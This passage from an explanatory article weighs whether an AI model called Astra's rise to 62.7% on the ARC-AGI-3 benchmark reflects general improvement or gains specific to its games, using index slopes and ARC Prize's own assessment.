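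The speed of the rise on ARC-AGI-3 also does little to show whether the gain was general or specific to these games. The benchmark is not among the 59 in Epoch AI's index, so it has no published slope there. If it had the same slope as the original ARC-AGI, going from 0.43% to 62.7% would take about 28 points on the index, more than the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. That would suggest a gain specific to these games. With a slope of 0.5, the same rise would take only 12 points, which a general improvement might more easily explain. Researchers can't estimate the slope reliably until many models score well above zero.

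ARC Prize regards Astra's result as meaningful progress towards generalisation but does not claim that the model has general intelligence. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the work people do. To test the two readings better, researchers would need an unfamiliar task on which existing models already differ, and would have to test models from many developers before any developer could train for it. When ARC-AGI-3 was new, scores were too low for this comparison. By the time one model scored well, developers had had months to prepare.
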